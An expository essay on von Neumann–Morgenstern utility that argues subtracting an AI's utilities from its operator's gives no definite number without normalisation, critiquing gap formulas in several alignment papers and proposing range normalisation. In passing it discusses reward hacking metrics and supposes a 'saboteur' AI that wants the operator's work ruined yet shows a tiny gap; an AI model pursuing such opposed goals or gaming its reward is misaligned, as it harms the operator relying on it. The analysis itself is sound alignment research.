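# Why a utility difference between two agents is ill-defined without normalisation

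## What a utility function fixes and what it leaves free

An AI system usually acts for a person or group, such as a single user, a company or a public body, called its operator. The AI's goals may differ from the operator's. To tell whether one system's goals are closer to its operator's than another's, or whether further training has narrowed the difference, we need to know how large the difference is.

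In decision theory, a utility function represents an agent's goals by assigning a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The difference between an AI's utility function and its operator's has no definite value, because each function contains two arbitrary choices that have nothing to do with what the agent wants. A theorem from the 1940s separates those choices from the facts about the agent, and the part of its proof that does so needs only school algebra.

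### Preferences over lotteries

An outcome is a complete result that an agent may prefer or disprefer to others. Any numbers that rise in the right order can represent a ranking of outcomes, but such numbers are of little use once chance is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which one pair of options has the numbers 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. An even chance over the first pair averages 3, and over the second pair 2.5. But if the numbers represent only a ranking, 10 will do just as well as 5 for the top option, which raises the second average to 5 and reverses the comparison without any change in the agent's preferences.

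The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern got round this by starting from preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1, and lotteries can themselves be prizes in other lotteries, in which case only the final probabilities count. Write pL + (1 − p)M for the lottery that yields L with probability p and M otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern (vNM for short) put four conditions, or axioms, on the agent's preferences:

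- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M for the agent, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N, for any third lottery N and any p above 0.

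The words "exactly when" in the last axiom matter because a one-way version, in which preferences between plain lotteries carry over to the mixed ones but not the reverse, does not guarantee a utility function. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and an agent ranks getting one of them for certain below every other lottery over the two, but is indifferent among those other lotteries. These preferences satisfy the one-way version, but no utility function fits them.

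Continuity may be less demanding than it first looks. Many people would deny that any probability of death, however small, is worth accepting for a gain of $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a very small chance of death.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet the four conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes whose expected value orders lotteries as the agent does. To calculate a lottery's expected value, or expected utility, multiply the number u assigns to each outcome by that outcome's probability and add the results. Such a function is called a vNM utility. The theorem guarantees only that the agent's preferences match those of someone maximising the expected value of u. It gives no reason to suppose that the agent consults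 u, or that an AI stores such numbers.

One way to construct a vNM utility function, which also shows what its numbers mean, is to compare each outcome with lotteries over the agent's best and worst outcomes. By continuity, each outcome x has some probability q(x) such that the agent is indifferent between x and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability q(x) and the worst otherwise. By independence, the agent is also indifferent between any lottery and the one formed by replacing each of its prizes with the matching best-or-worst lottery. The new lottery yields the best outcome with a probability equal to the average of the prizes' q values, weighted by the original lottery's probabilities. The agent prefers whichever lottery makes that probability larger, so the q values serve as a vNM utility.

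### Two numbers fix the rest

Other functions would represent the same preferences equally well. The number of these functions, and how they differ from one another, determine what we can infer from a utility function.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 0.75, the lottery's expected utility. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4, which is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Each number on the second scale is four times its counterpart on the first, plus 1.

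A positive affine transformation replaces a utility function u with au + b, where a is greater than 0. The multiplier a changes the size of the unit, and the constant b shifts the zero. The agent's preferences stay the same because the expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, which leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged.

*Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015), a teaching note for an MIT economics course, proves the converse, that two functions representing the same preferences can differ in no other way. Suppose U and V are both vNM utilities for one agent, who prefers outcome x to outcome y. Then U(x) > U(y) and V(x) > V(y), but nothing else constrains these four numbers.

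Now bring in a third outcome z that lies between x and y in the agent's ranking. By continuity there is a probability λ at which the agent is indifferent between z and the lottery λx + (1 − λ)y. That indifference is a fact about the agent, and it has no utility numbers in it. Both functions have to respect it:

U(z) = U(y) + λ[U(x) − U(y)]

V(z) = V(y) + λ[V(x) − V(y)]

So once U has its values for x and y, its value for z follows, and the same goes for V. Solving the first equation for λ and putting the result into the second gives

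V(z) = aU(z) + b, where a = [V(x) − V(y)] / [U(x) − U(y)] and b = V(y) − aU(y).

The multiplier a is positive because both differences in it are positive. Neither a nor b depends on z, so the same two constants work for every outcome between x and y.

Denti leaves the outcomes outside that interval to the reader. The same argument works for them, with the middle outcome compared to a lottery over the other two. If the agent prefers z to x, it is indifferent between x and λz + (1 − λ)y for some λ, so U(z) = U(y) + [U(x) − U(y)]/λ. If z is worse than y, the agent is indifferent between y and λx + (1 − λ)z for some λ, so U(z) = U(y) − [λ/(1 − λ)][U(x) − U(y)]. In each case V satisfies the same equation with the same λ, so V(z) = aU(z) + b with the same a and b as before.

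The one exception is an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Its utility function is constant, so there is no pair x and y with different utilities to start from, and its preferences do not constrain a.

For everybody else, only the zero point and the unit of the utility function are free. Squaring the traveller's utilities, for example, would keep the three cities in order, but Bangkok would drop from 0.75 to 0.5625. The squared function would therefore describe a traveller with different preferences, who is indifferent at a 56.25% chance of Cardiff instead of 75%.

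### An operator and two AIs

An operator H and two AIs, A and B, all face the same five outcomes: Best, P, Q, R and Worst. These could be the results of work that H has handed over, where Best is the work done as H would like it, Worst is the work ruined, and P, Q and R are three different partial results.

| | Best | P | Q | R | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
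| B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each figure is an indifference probability, like the traveller's 3/4. A is indifferent between P and a gamble with a 90% chance of Best and a 10% chance of Worst. H is indifferent between any of the three partial results and a coin toss between Best and Worst. B is indifferent between Q and a gamble with a 15% chance of Best, and between P and one with an 85% chance, with Worst as the other outcome in both.

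The disagreements affect the agents' choices. If each agent must choose between P for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of Best and a 30% chance of Worst, H gambles, because the gamble's expected utility of 0.7 is higher than H's utility of 0.5 for P. A and B choose P. If Q replaces P, H and B gamble, while A chooses Q.

Denti proves that an AI with preferences over lotteries cannot differ from its operator merely by being indifferent about some things the operator cares about, unless it is indifferent about everything. Suppose that whenever one agent finds L at least as good as M, a second agent does too. Then either the two have identical preferences or the second is indifferent between everything. To see why, suppose the first agent strictly prefers x to y but the second is indifferent between them. For any other outcome z, the first agent is indifferent between whichever of x, y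 and z it ranks in the middle and some lottery over the other two. The second agent must share that indifference, so it must also be indifferent between z and both x and y. An AI that has any preferences at all, and whose preferences are not exactly the operator's, will therefore strictly prefer M to L for some pair of lotteries where the operator finds L at least as good. This tells us whether two agents differ, but it does not yet define the size of the difference.

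Writing H as a row of five numbers assumes that the operator has a vNM utility, which is contested when the operator is human. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. This pair of preferences, known as the Allais paradox, violates independence, so no vNM utility can represent it. Completeness is also in doubt, since it is unclear why a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching sixty.

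Gaps in a person's preferences are the easier of these problems to handle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that it be possible to fill the gaps without violating the other requirements of rationality. H can then represent one way to fill them, though there may be many. An operator with Allais's preferences has no vNM utility function, so the row for H is at best an approximation for that person. From here on, we assume that H, A and B all satisfy the four axioms.

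### What survives a change of unit and zero

The figures for H, A and B use one possible choice of unit and zero, with Best set to 1 and Worst to 0 for each agent. This lets everyone read the numbers as probabilities, but the agents' preferences don't require it. Multiplying B's utilities by 20 and subtracting 10 changes the row (1, 0.85, 0.15, 0.5, 0) to (10, 7, −7, 0, −10), and B will still choose the same lotteries.

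| Quantity | B as first written | B as 20u − 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of P | 0.85 | 7 |
| Sign of the utility of Q | positive | negative |
| Utility of P minus utility of R | 0.35 | 7 |
| (P minus R) divided by (R minus Worst) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Replacing u with au + b, where a > 0, changes the difference u(P) − u(R) to a[u(P) − u(R)], so b cancels but a remains. Dividing by another nonzero difference from the same function cancels a too, so the ratio stays the same. A utility level depends on both a and b, so it can be given any value, and a negative utility doesn't show that the agent regards an outcome as bad. The sign of a difference doesn't change, because it shows only which of two outcomes the agent prefers.

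Ratios of utility differences stay the same when the scale changes because they reflect the agent's preferences between lotteries. B's step from Q up to R is as large as the step from R up to P, 0.35 in each case, so their ratio is 1. This means that B is indifferent between R for certain and an even chance of P or Q. The distance from Worst to P is 0.85 of the distance from Worst to Best, and on the rewritten scale it is 17/20, which is also 0.85. A utility function over five outcomes has five numbers. Two are free, and the agent's three indifference probabilities then determine the other three.

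Everyday temperature scales have the same structure. The note *On Temperature* links Celsius and Fahrenheit by the equation 9C = 5F − 160, and the height of the mercury is the same whichever scale is printed beside it. Calling one temperature twice another is as meaningless on these scales as it is for utility. A commenter on the LessWrong post *terminology suggestion say degrees utility instead of utils* observes that 30 °C is twice 15 °C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 86 and 59. The post recommends saying "degrees utility" so that nobody mistakes utility for an amount of stuff that one can add up or double. It notes that the analogy is imperfect because temperature has an absolute zero.

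The analogy with temperature fails more seriously when there is a second agent. Reading two thermometers with unfamiliar markings in melting ice and again in boiling water gives the conversion between their scales, because both measure the same temperature each time. Presenting H and A with the same outcome P does not give a conversion between their utility scales. Each scale assigns P a value, but P has no single quantity of utility that both scales measure. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter on the theory of rational choice, argues that an outside mechanism for calibrating each individual's utility would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from there being different subjects and not from their minds being hidden. If that is right, even complete access to A's internals and H's brain would not provide a common quantity for calibrating their scales against each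 other.

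## Why subtracting one agent's utility from another's gives no definite number

Several recent papers on AI alignment measure how far an AI's goals are from its operator's by subtracting one agent's utility from the other's. The result depends partly on the unit and zero chosen for each utility function.

### Formulas that subtract utilities

Under the simplest rule, an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when their utility functions are equal, U_A = U_H. That rule would exclude an AI with exactly H's preferences whose utilities are ten times H's. A looser rule would require U_A(x) ≥ U_H(x) for every outcome x. Any AI, even one that wants the opposite of what H wants, satisfies the looser rule once we add a large enough constant to its utilities.

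Suppose an AI gives outcome x a utility of 4 and outcome y a utility of 3, while its operator gives them 2 and 1. Both agents prefer x to y, and the AI satisfies the looser rule. The AI's utilities are the operator's plus 2, and subtracting 2 from them would not affect any of its choices. Without that subtraction, the AI's 3 for y is higher than the operator's 2 for x, so the AI appears to want the worse outcome more than the operator wants the better one. This would sound alarming if one person died in x and ten died in y. Requiring the AI only to rank outcomes as the operator does would avoid the problem.

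Other proposals turn the difference into a score. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent questions a stakeholder, writes a list of weighted criteria from the answers, and gives that list to other agents as their goal. The paper defines the "utility gap" as the mean of (U* − û)², where U* is the stakeholder's true utility and û is the proxy that the working agents pursue. It also describes U* as ordinal, meaning that only the order of its values carries information, and counts a proxy as functionally aligned if it puts outputs in the same order as U*. The formula conflicts with that description, because a proxy equal to U* + 100 is functionally aligned but has a utility gap of 10,000.

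The same mismatch occurs in a doctoral thesis on language models. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, calls an AI aligned with a human if it gives y₁ a higher utility than y₂ whenever the human does. The thesis then measures the "alignment gap" by averaging this quantity over pairs of actions:

|[U_H(y₁) − U_H(y₂)] − [U_A(y₁) − U_A(y₂)]|

Adding a constant to either agent's utilities does not change this expression, because the constant cancels inside the brackets, but changing either agent's unit does. For a stricter standard that requires the two functions to be equal, Jiang uses the mean of |U_H(y) − U_A(y)|, which depends on both the agents' units and their zero points.

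In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards for what it does in each situation. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures misalignment by subtracting the true reward R* from the proxy reward R̂ that the system receives in training, then averaging the absolute difference over the situations and actions that the system's behaviour leads to. Singha defines reward hacking as occurring when R̂ is much greater than R* for some action in some situation. A proxy equal to R* + 1,000 would therefore count as producing reward hacking everywhere, even though it favours exactly the same behaviour as R* in a task with a fixed number of steps.

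Singha also assumes that the expected gap stays below some increasing function of two kinds of disagreement, one among the system's own value estimates and one among human annotators. Expressing R* in a smaller unit, which makes its values larger, can make the gap arbitrarily large without changing either kind of disagreement. The assumption therefore can't hold for every scale of R*, and it has no definite meaning until we fix one.

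Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, use a bound instead of an average. In their model, an AI chooses at each step between acting alone and asking a human, while the human chooses between trusting the AI and overseeing it. They assume that the human's expected total reward and the AI's never differ by more than some number δ, whatever the situation and however the two behave. So if the AI gains more than 2δ by acting alone instead of asking, the human gains too. This follows because the human's value for acting alone is at least the AI's minus δ, and the human's value for asking is at most the AI's plus δ. The human's gain is therefore at least the AI's gain minus 2δ.

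This result is correct for any numbers that meet its condition, so a change of scale can never lead us to a false conclusion, but it can stop us from drawing one at all. For example, H's and A's original utilities never differ by more than 0.4, so the threshold is 0.8. A gains 0.9 from having P instead of Worst, so we can correctly infer that H prefers P too. If we add 100 to all of A's utilities, the largest difference rises to 100.4 and the threshold to 200.8, while A's gain is still 0.9. We can then no longer infer that H prefers P, although neither agent's preferences have changed.

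Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, subtracts the expected true reward from the expected proxy reward only when the two have "a declared common scale", and warns that the result depends on the proxy's unit and zero. For example, if the proxy is the true reward plus a constant c, the difference is c, but both rank outputs identically. A system that generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score will then keep the one with the highest true reward, however large c is.

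### The argument against the raw gap

Four claims together rule out U_A(x) − U_H(x) as a measure of how far apart two agents' goals are:

- The agents' preferences over lotteries are the only facts available for setting the scales of their utility functions.
- Replacing an agent's utility function u with au + b, where a is positive, leaves that agent's preferences as they were.
- A measure of the distance between two agents' goals should not change unless the preferences of at least one of them change.
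- Replacing U_A with aU_A + b changes U_A(x) − U_H(x), except when the changes in unit and zero happen to cancel at x.

The claim about au + b follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and the claim about the subtraction is arithmetic. Anyone defending the raw gap therefore has to dispute one of the other claims, either by finding a further fact that sets the scales or by accepting a measure that can change while both agents' preferences stay the same.

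Work on how to combine people's well-being usually represents each person's well-being by numbers and requires conclusions to still hold after certain changes to those numbers. The philosopher Jacob Nebel points out that multiplying a person's numbers by ten could record either a change of unit, like writing a length in millimetres instead of centimetres, or a real change that makes the differences in that person's well-being ten times as large. His framework distinguishes the two cases by replacing the numbers with the levels of well-being they stand for.

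On such a view, an agent whose utilities we write as 10H might really have ten times as much at stake as H. That would be a fact beyond the agent's preferences, so the claim that preferences are all we have would be false. But the agent's choices would not reveal this fact, so someone who knows only the agent's preferences cannot tell whether the factor of ten corresponds to a real difference.

We can also put the requirement on a measure of distance as an equation. Write D(U_H, U_A) for any proposed measure. If preferences are all that counts, then

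D(U_H, U_A) = D(cU_H + d, aU_A + b)

for every positive a and c and every b and d. The raw gap fails this test badly.

### What a change of scale can do to the gap

**The gap at one outcome can take any value.** To make the gap between A and H at an outcome x equal t, we can leave H's utilities unchanged and replace U_A with aU_A + b, where a is any positive number and b = t + U_H(x) − aU_A(x). A's new utility at x is U_H(x) + t, so the gap is t. At P, for example, A has 0.9 and H has 0.5, a gap of +0.4. Halving all of A's utilities changes the gap to 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. A's preferences are the same in both cases, so the sign of the gap doesn't show whether A overvalues or undervalues P by H's standards.

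Jiang's main formula compares gains instead of levels, which removes the freedom to choose b but not a. A's gain from Worst to P is 0.9 and H's is 0.5. If we multiply A's utilities by 5/9, the gains become equal. Some choice of unit makes the gains equal for any two outcomes that A and H rank in the same strict order. If they rank the outcomes in opposite orders, no choice of unit does, because one gain is positive and the other negative. So for a single pair of outcomes, comparing gains reliably shows only whether the agents agree about which is better.

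**Two agents with identical preferences can show a large gap.** We can write the utilities of an AI with exactly H's preferences as either H's plus 1 or H's times 10. The table shows the gap each formula gives when the five outcomes have equal weight.

| Formula | AI written as H + 1 | AI written as 10H |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of (U_H − U_A)², as in Masters and colleagues | 1 | 28.35 |
| Mean of \|U_H − U_A\|, as in Jiang's stricter version and Singha | 1 | 4.5 |
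| Mean difference between gains, as in Jiang's main version | 0 | 2.88 |
| Largest \|U_H − U_A\|, as in Overman and Bayati | 1 | 9 |
| Mean of U_A − U_H, as in Wahi, if we ignore the need for a common scale | 1 | 4.5 |

The figure of 28.35 comes from subtracting H from 10H, which leaves 9H. The squares of H's utilities are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, with a mean of 0.35, and 81 × 0.35 = 28.35. With a multiplier k in place of 10, the mean squared gap is 0.35(k − 1)², which has no upper limit. The correct answer in every cell of the table is 0, since the AI and H would never disagree about a lottery.

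Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since optimisation began, to distinguish a proxy that was inaccurate from the outset from one that the system has learned to exploit. This removes any constant offset but not a difference in scale. Suppose the proxy is a times the true reward, plus c. If expected true reward rises by some amount during training, the gap grows by a − 1 times that amount. With a = 10, an improvement of 0.5 in true reward widens the gap by 4.5. This looks like worsening reward hacking, even though the proxy and the true reward represent the same preferences and the system is improving by the operator's own standard. Wahi's advice to report both rewards separately would catch this case, because both would be rising.

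**Two agents with opposed preferences can have a mean squared gap close to zero.** Suppose an AI's utilities are 1 − H, which gives 0 for Best, 0.5 for P, Q and R, and 1 for Worst. The AI prefers one lottery to another exactly when H ranks them the other way round. The mean squared gap between the two agents' utilities is 0.4. Multiplying both agents' utilities by 0.01 reduces it to 0.00004, and smaller multipliers bring it as close to zero as we like.

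The problem remains if we fix H's scale and let only the AI's vary. We can write the opposed AI's utilities as 0.495 for Best, 0.5 for P, Q and R, and 0.505 for Worst. These utilities represent the same preferences as before, but their mean squared gap from H's is only 0.102. The AI with utilities 10H, which wants everything H wants, has a gap of 28.35. If H chose the AI with the smaller gap, H would therefore choose the one that wants H's work ruined.

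The comparison in the worked example can reverse even without such extreme cases. With the original utilities, A's mean squared gap from H is 0.096 and B's is 0.049, so B looks closer to H. Multiplying A's utilities by 0.7 reduces its gap to 0.028, which makes A look closer. Without a reason to prefer one scale for A's utilities over the other, we can't use the raw gap to determine which AI's goals are closer to the operator's.

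### Which comparisons need a shared unit or a shared zero

Economists met this problem earlier, when they asked how a government or an impartial observer could rank policies by their effects on many people's welfare. In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed stating precisely which changes to people's utility numbers leave the information in them unchanged. A claim is then meaningful if it still holds after any of those changes. The same test applies to an operator and an AI, and it shows that some comparisons between their utilities require much weaker assumptions than others.

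The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels, such as whether one individual is at least as well off in x as another is in y, from comparisons of gains and losses. Either kind is interpersonal when it compares one individual's utilities with another's. The next table applies this distinction to H and A. Its last column lists the changes of scale that don't affect whether each claim is true, and the usual name for the assumption that only those changes make no difference.

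| Claim about H and A | Shared unit? | Shared zero? | Harmless changes of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer P to Worst | No | No | Any positive a and any b for each agent (no comparability) |
| A's gain from Worst to P is nine times its gain from P to Best | No | No | Any positive a and any b for each agent (no comparability) |
| A gains more than H from Worst to P | Yes | No | The same a for both, any b for each (unit comparability) |
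| A's utility at P is higher than H's | Yes | Yes | The same a and the same b for both (full comparability) |
| A's utility at P is 1.8 times H's | Yes | Yes, and nobody may move it | The same a for both, and no b (ratio-scale comparability) |

Utilities derived from preferences over lotteries fall in the first two rows of the table. Halving A's utilities turns its 0.9 into 0.45, which is below H's 0.5, so it reverses both the claim about gains and the claim about levels. The formulas in Masters and colleagues, Overman and Bayati, and Singha compare levels, as does Jiang's stricter version, so they require a shared unit and a shared zero. Jiang's main version, which compares gains, and Wahi's growth in the gap require only a shared unit.

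d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out what happens when individuals share one of the two but not the other. A shared unit with separate zeros is enough to compare gains. It might seem that a shared zero with separate units would also be worth something, but they proved that it adds nothing. If a rule for ranking policies is unaffected by separate changes of unit together with a common shift of the zero, it must also be unaffected by separate shifts of the zero.

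Suppose we rescale H's and A's utilities in two steps. The first step halves A's utilities, then adds 1 to both agents' utilities. The second doubles A's utilities, then subtracts 1 from both agents' utilities. Each step moves the zero by the same amount for both agents. After both steps, H's utilities are back where they started, but A's are 1 higher at every outcome. Separate units therefore let us shift one agent's utilities relative to the other's, even under the rule that both must share a zero.

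Zero would be more useful if it marked, for each agent, an outcome that was neither good nor bad for that agent. "P is good for A and bad for H" would then make sense without a shared unit. But an agent's preferences over lotteries don't determine which outcome that is, and the claim still wouldn't give the size of the difference between the two agents' utilities.

Comparing levels requires only a single ranking of everybody's levels, an ordinal matter, as Roberts (2006) points out in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, so it can seem less demanding than the table implies. With vNM utilities, however, two matching levels would settle the whole conversion. If H and A had the same level at Worst, and H's level at Best were the same as A's at P, then A's 0 would correspond to H's 0 and A's 0.9 to H's 1. Every other value would follow, just as ice and boiling water fix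 the conversion between two thermometers. Comparing the two agents' levels at enough points therefore already gives a shared unit and zero.

Even if H and A shared a scale, 0.4 would need a unit, as a length does. We could still multiply both agents' utilities by ten, and the gap at P would become 4. The shared scale would settle how gaps compare, so it could be a fact that A's gap from H at one outcome was twice its gap at another.

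Roberts also distinguishes two reasons for leaving out interpersonal comparisons. They may be meaningless, or they may be meaningful but nobody has the information needed to make them. In the second case, there may be ways to estimate that information. The argument against the raw gap is compatible with either view, because on both views the preferences of H and A do not supply the unit. This leaves open whether something else could supply one.

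### When the numbers already have a scale

One objection is that an AI's reward function is code, and code contains definite numbers. For example, Overman and Bayati test their model in a small grid world where an AI must reach a goal without crossing lava. The reward function deducts 50 for each unsafe action, 0.1 whenever the AI asks for help, 0.1 whenever the human oversees, and 0.05 for each step. The program can run without anyone specifying a unit for these numbers.

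The objection is right that the numbers are definite, and they can also make a practical difference. Overman and Bayati's training procedure adds a small bonus for varied behaviour. Multiplying the rewards by ten without changing that bonus would make the bonus count for less, and training might produce a different result. Adding a constant to the reward for every step can also change the result when the AI can influence how many steps it takes. An extra 0.05 per step would cancel the penalty meant to encourage efficiency. Moving the zero point is different because it adds the same amount to every complete outcome, not to every step.

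None of this supplies a unit for comparing the AI with its operator. If we multiply every term in the grid-world reward by ten, the penalty for one unsafe action still equals the penalty for 500 requests for help. That ratio, not the 50 on its own, determines which lotteries over complete runs are better. The code also contains nothing about a real person's utilities. The "human" in Overman and Bayati's grid world is a second program, trained alongside the AI and given the same reward function, so the gap between them is zero by design. If an actual operator thought lava less serious or interruptions more annoying, finding the gap would require putting that operator's preferences on the same scale as the program's, and the code doesn't specify how to do that. A trained AI's choices also might not reflect its reward function, in which case the numbers in the code would not be the AI's utilities.

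A stronger objection concerns systems that learn their reward function from the operator's own scores. Jiang describes the standard method of choosing the reward model that minimises the mean squared difference between its predictions and the scores in the training data. If an operator scores work from 0 to 10, the model learns to predict scores on the same scale. Subtracting a prediction of 6 from a score of 8 then gives an error of 2 points, and the unit is not arbitrary. Masters and colleagues' formula has a similar basis in practice. Their proxy is a weighted average of how well an output meets each criterion, so it always lies between 0 and 1. They train it on reference lists of weighted criteria that stand in for the stakeholder's utility.

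In these cases the subtraction is legitimate because one number is the operator's score and the other is a prediction of that score, so both are on the operator's scale. The difference measures the prediction's error. It does not compare the operator's utility with that of a second agent that has its own preferences. An AI trained on the predictions could come to want something else, and its utility function would then have its own unit and zero.

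The operator's scores must also match the operator's preferences between lotteries if they are to be vNM utilities. If a piece of work scores 8, the operator must be indifferent between it and a lottery with an 80% chance of work scored 10 and a 20% chance of work scored 0. Someone might score work sensibly from best to worst without having such preferences. The 2-point error would then still be a definite difference between ratings, but it would not measure a difference in what the operator would choose under uncertainty.

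The learned reward inherits its unit from the training data only if the data contain scores. Jiang gives another method for data that show just the best action. It penalises the reward model unless the model's reward for that action exceeds its reward for each alternative by at least a margin the developer picks. Doubling both the margin and all of the model's rewards doubles the penalty, so if the model can produce the larger rewards, doubling the margin simply doubles the best-fitting rewards. The unit of the learned reward therefore depends on the developer's choice of margin. Its zero is arbitrary, because adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the penalty.

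The last objection is that a raw gap of zero can be informative, and this is correct. If U_A(x) = U_H(x) for every outcome x, then A and H assign the same expected utility to every lottery, so their preferences are identical, whatever unit and zero we started from. Conversely, if two agents have the same preferences, we can choose scales that make their utility functions equal everywhere. So some choice of scales makes the gap zero for every outcome exactly when the agents agree about all lotteries. An AI that matches its operator only on the outcomes in a test set may differ on the rest.

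A small gap need not mean nearly identical preferences, as the saboteur with a gap of 0.00004 shows. No other formula that uses outcomes one at a time can do better. Moving each agent's zero can turn the pair of utilities that H and A have at one outcome into any other pair, so a measure that passes the test has to give the same result for every pair. With two outcomes, only which one each agent prefers is unaffected by changes of unit and zero. D'Aspremont and Gevers, drawing on Sen, note that it takes at least three measurements to compare gains in any interesting way. The figures of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for H at P meet that condition when we read them as indifference probabilities, because each relates P to both Best and Worst.

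## Scaling each agent from its worst outcome to its best

Range normalisation sets an agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, and places everything else in proportion:

r(x) = [u(x) − min u] / [max u − min u]

Here min u and max u are the lowest and highest values of u over the outcomes under consideration. If we replace u with au + b, where a is positive, the minimum becomes a·min u + b and the maximum a·max u + b. The constant b cancels in both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves a[u(x) − min u] / a[max u − min u], and then a cancels too. Every utility function that represents the agent's preferences therefore gives the same r. Unlike the raw gap, a measure that uses only H's r and A's r doesn't depend on which of these functions we choose for each agent.

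The original figures for H, A and B are indifference probabilities between each agent's best and worst outcomes, so they are already range-normalised. The mean absolute gap from H over the five outcomes is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4)/5 = 0.24 for A and (0.35 + 0.35)/5 = 0.14 for B. B is closer, and no reweighting of the outcomes can make A closer, because B's gap is no larger than A's at any outcome. After normalisation, an AI whose utilities we write as 10H has a gap of 0, and the saboteur with utilities 1 − H has a gap of 0.4 whatever scale we first write its utilities on.

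### Why every agent should get the same range

A rule that gave every operator a range of 1 and every AI a range of 3 would also remove both free choices, so equal ranges need another justification. Most of the proposed justifications come from economists and philosophers who wanted to add different people's utilities. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces the "zero-one rule" to a 1959 work by Isbell. Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of everyone's range-normalised utilities.

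The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's preferences satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking axioms. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened those axioms and showed that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the new list. Their main change was to independence of irrelevant alternatives, which prevents preferences about unavailable options from affecting the ranking of available ones. They dropped its implication that the ranking must ignore how strongly people feel. Their reason, given in the quotation that opens their abstract, is that claiming one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x requires looking at how both of them compare x and y with other alternatives.

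It is easier to see which axioms do the work in Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. They imagine a planner who ranks options for a group, and they start from five requirements:

- The planner's ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- If everyone finds x at least as good as y, so does the planner, who strictly prefers x if anyone does.
- It makes no difference which person holds which preferences (anonymity).
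- Preferences about options outside the menu make no difference (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- Removing an option from the menu does not change the ranking of the rest (menu independence).

No rule meets all five conditions. Weakening either of the last two makes the five compatible, and in both cases the result is a sum of range-normalised utilities. The weakened versions apply only when each person is indifferent between the option in question and some lottery over the remaining options.

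For two people, the proof goes roughly as follows. By John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, the first two requirements make the planner's utility a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. Anonymity, with some help from the weakened axiom, makes the planner indifferent between an option that is best for the first person and worst for the second, and an option that is the reverse. On the 0-to-1 scale, the planner's utility equals the first person's weight for the first option and the second person's weight for the second option, so the weights are equal. If the menu has no such pair, we can add one without changing the ranking, because each person already has options as good as the new ones. The full theorem requires at least eight possible alternatives when there are two people.

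The equality therefore comes largely from anonymity, a demand for fairness between people. Anonymity is a weak reason to give H and A equal ranges, because an operator who wants to know how far an AI's goals are from the operator's isn't dividing anything between the two and has no obvious duty to be impartial.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, are more open about where they assume equal ranges. They add one axiom to Harsanyi's, which says that if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between p and q, and everybody else is indifferent, then society must be indifferent too. They measure strength of preference by the difference in r, so equal ranges are built into the measure. They call this a normative judgement, and accept that it treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". Karni's 1998 derivation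 makes a similar assumption about utility levels, namely that a lottery that yields a person's best outcome with probability λ and the worst otherwise gives everybody the same utility.

On this "equal stakes" reading, going from worst to best matters as much to one agent as to another. One objection is that one of them may care more. A commenter on a summary of Hausman's article objects that the rule would make a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as good as a human's. But "cares more" and "cares equally" are both interpersonal comparisons, and the two agents' choices between lotteries aren't enough to support either. Equal stakes is therefore an ethical stance or a convention unless something beyond preferences supports it.

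Hausman tries to derive equal ranges without appealing to fairness. He argues that if utility only records how far the world satisfies an agent's preferences, two people who are both at the bottom of their rankings have no satisfaction at all, so neither can have less than the other. Anyone who insists that Jill's bottom might still be lower than Ira's is using a second notion of utility. Hausman finds the results so implausible as comparisons of welfare that he rejects the idea that welfare is preference satisfaction. Weintraub argues in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* that Hausman's case for the zero-one rule as the only possible method fails.

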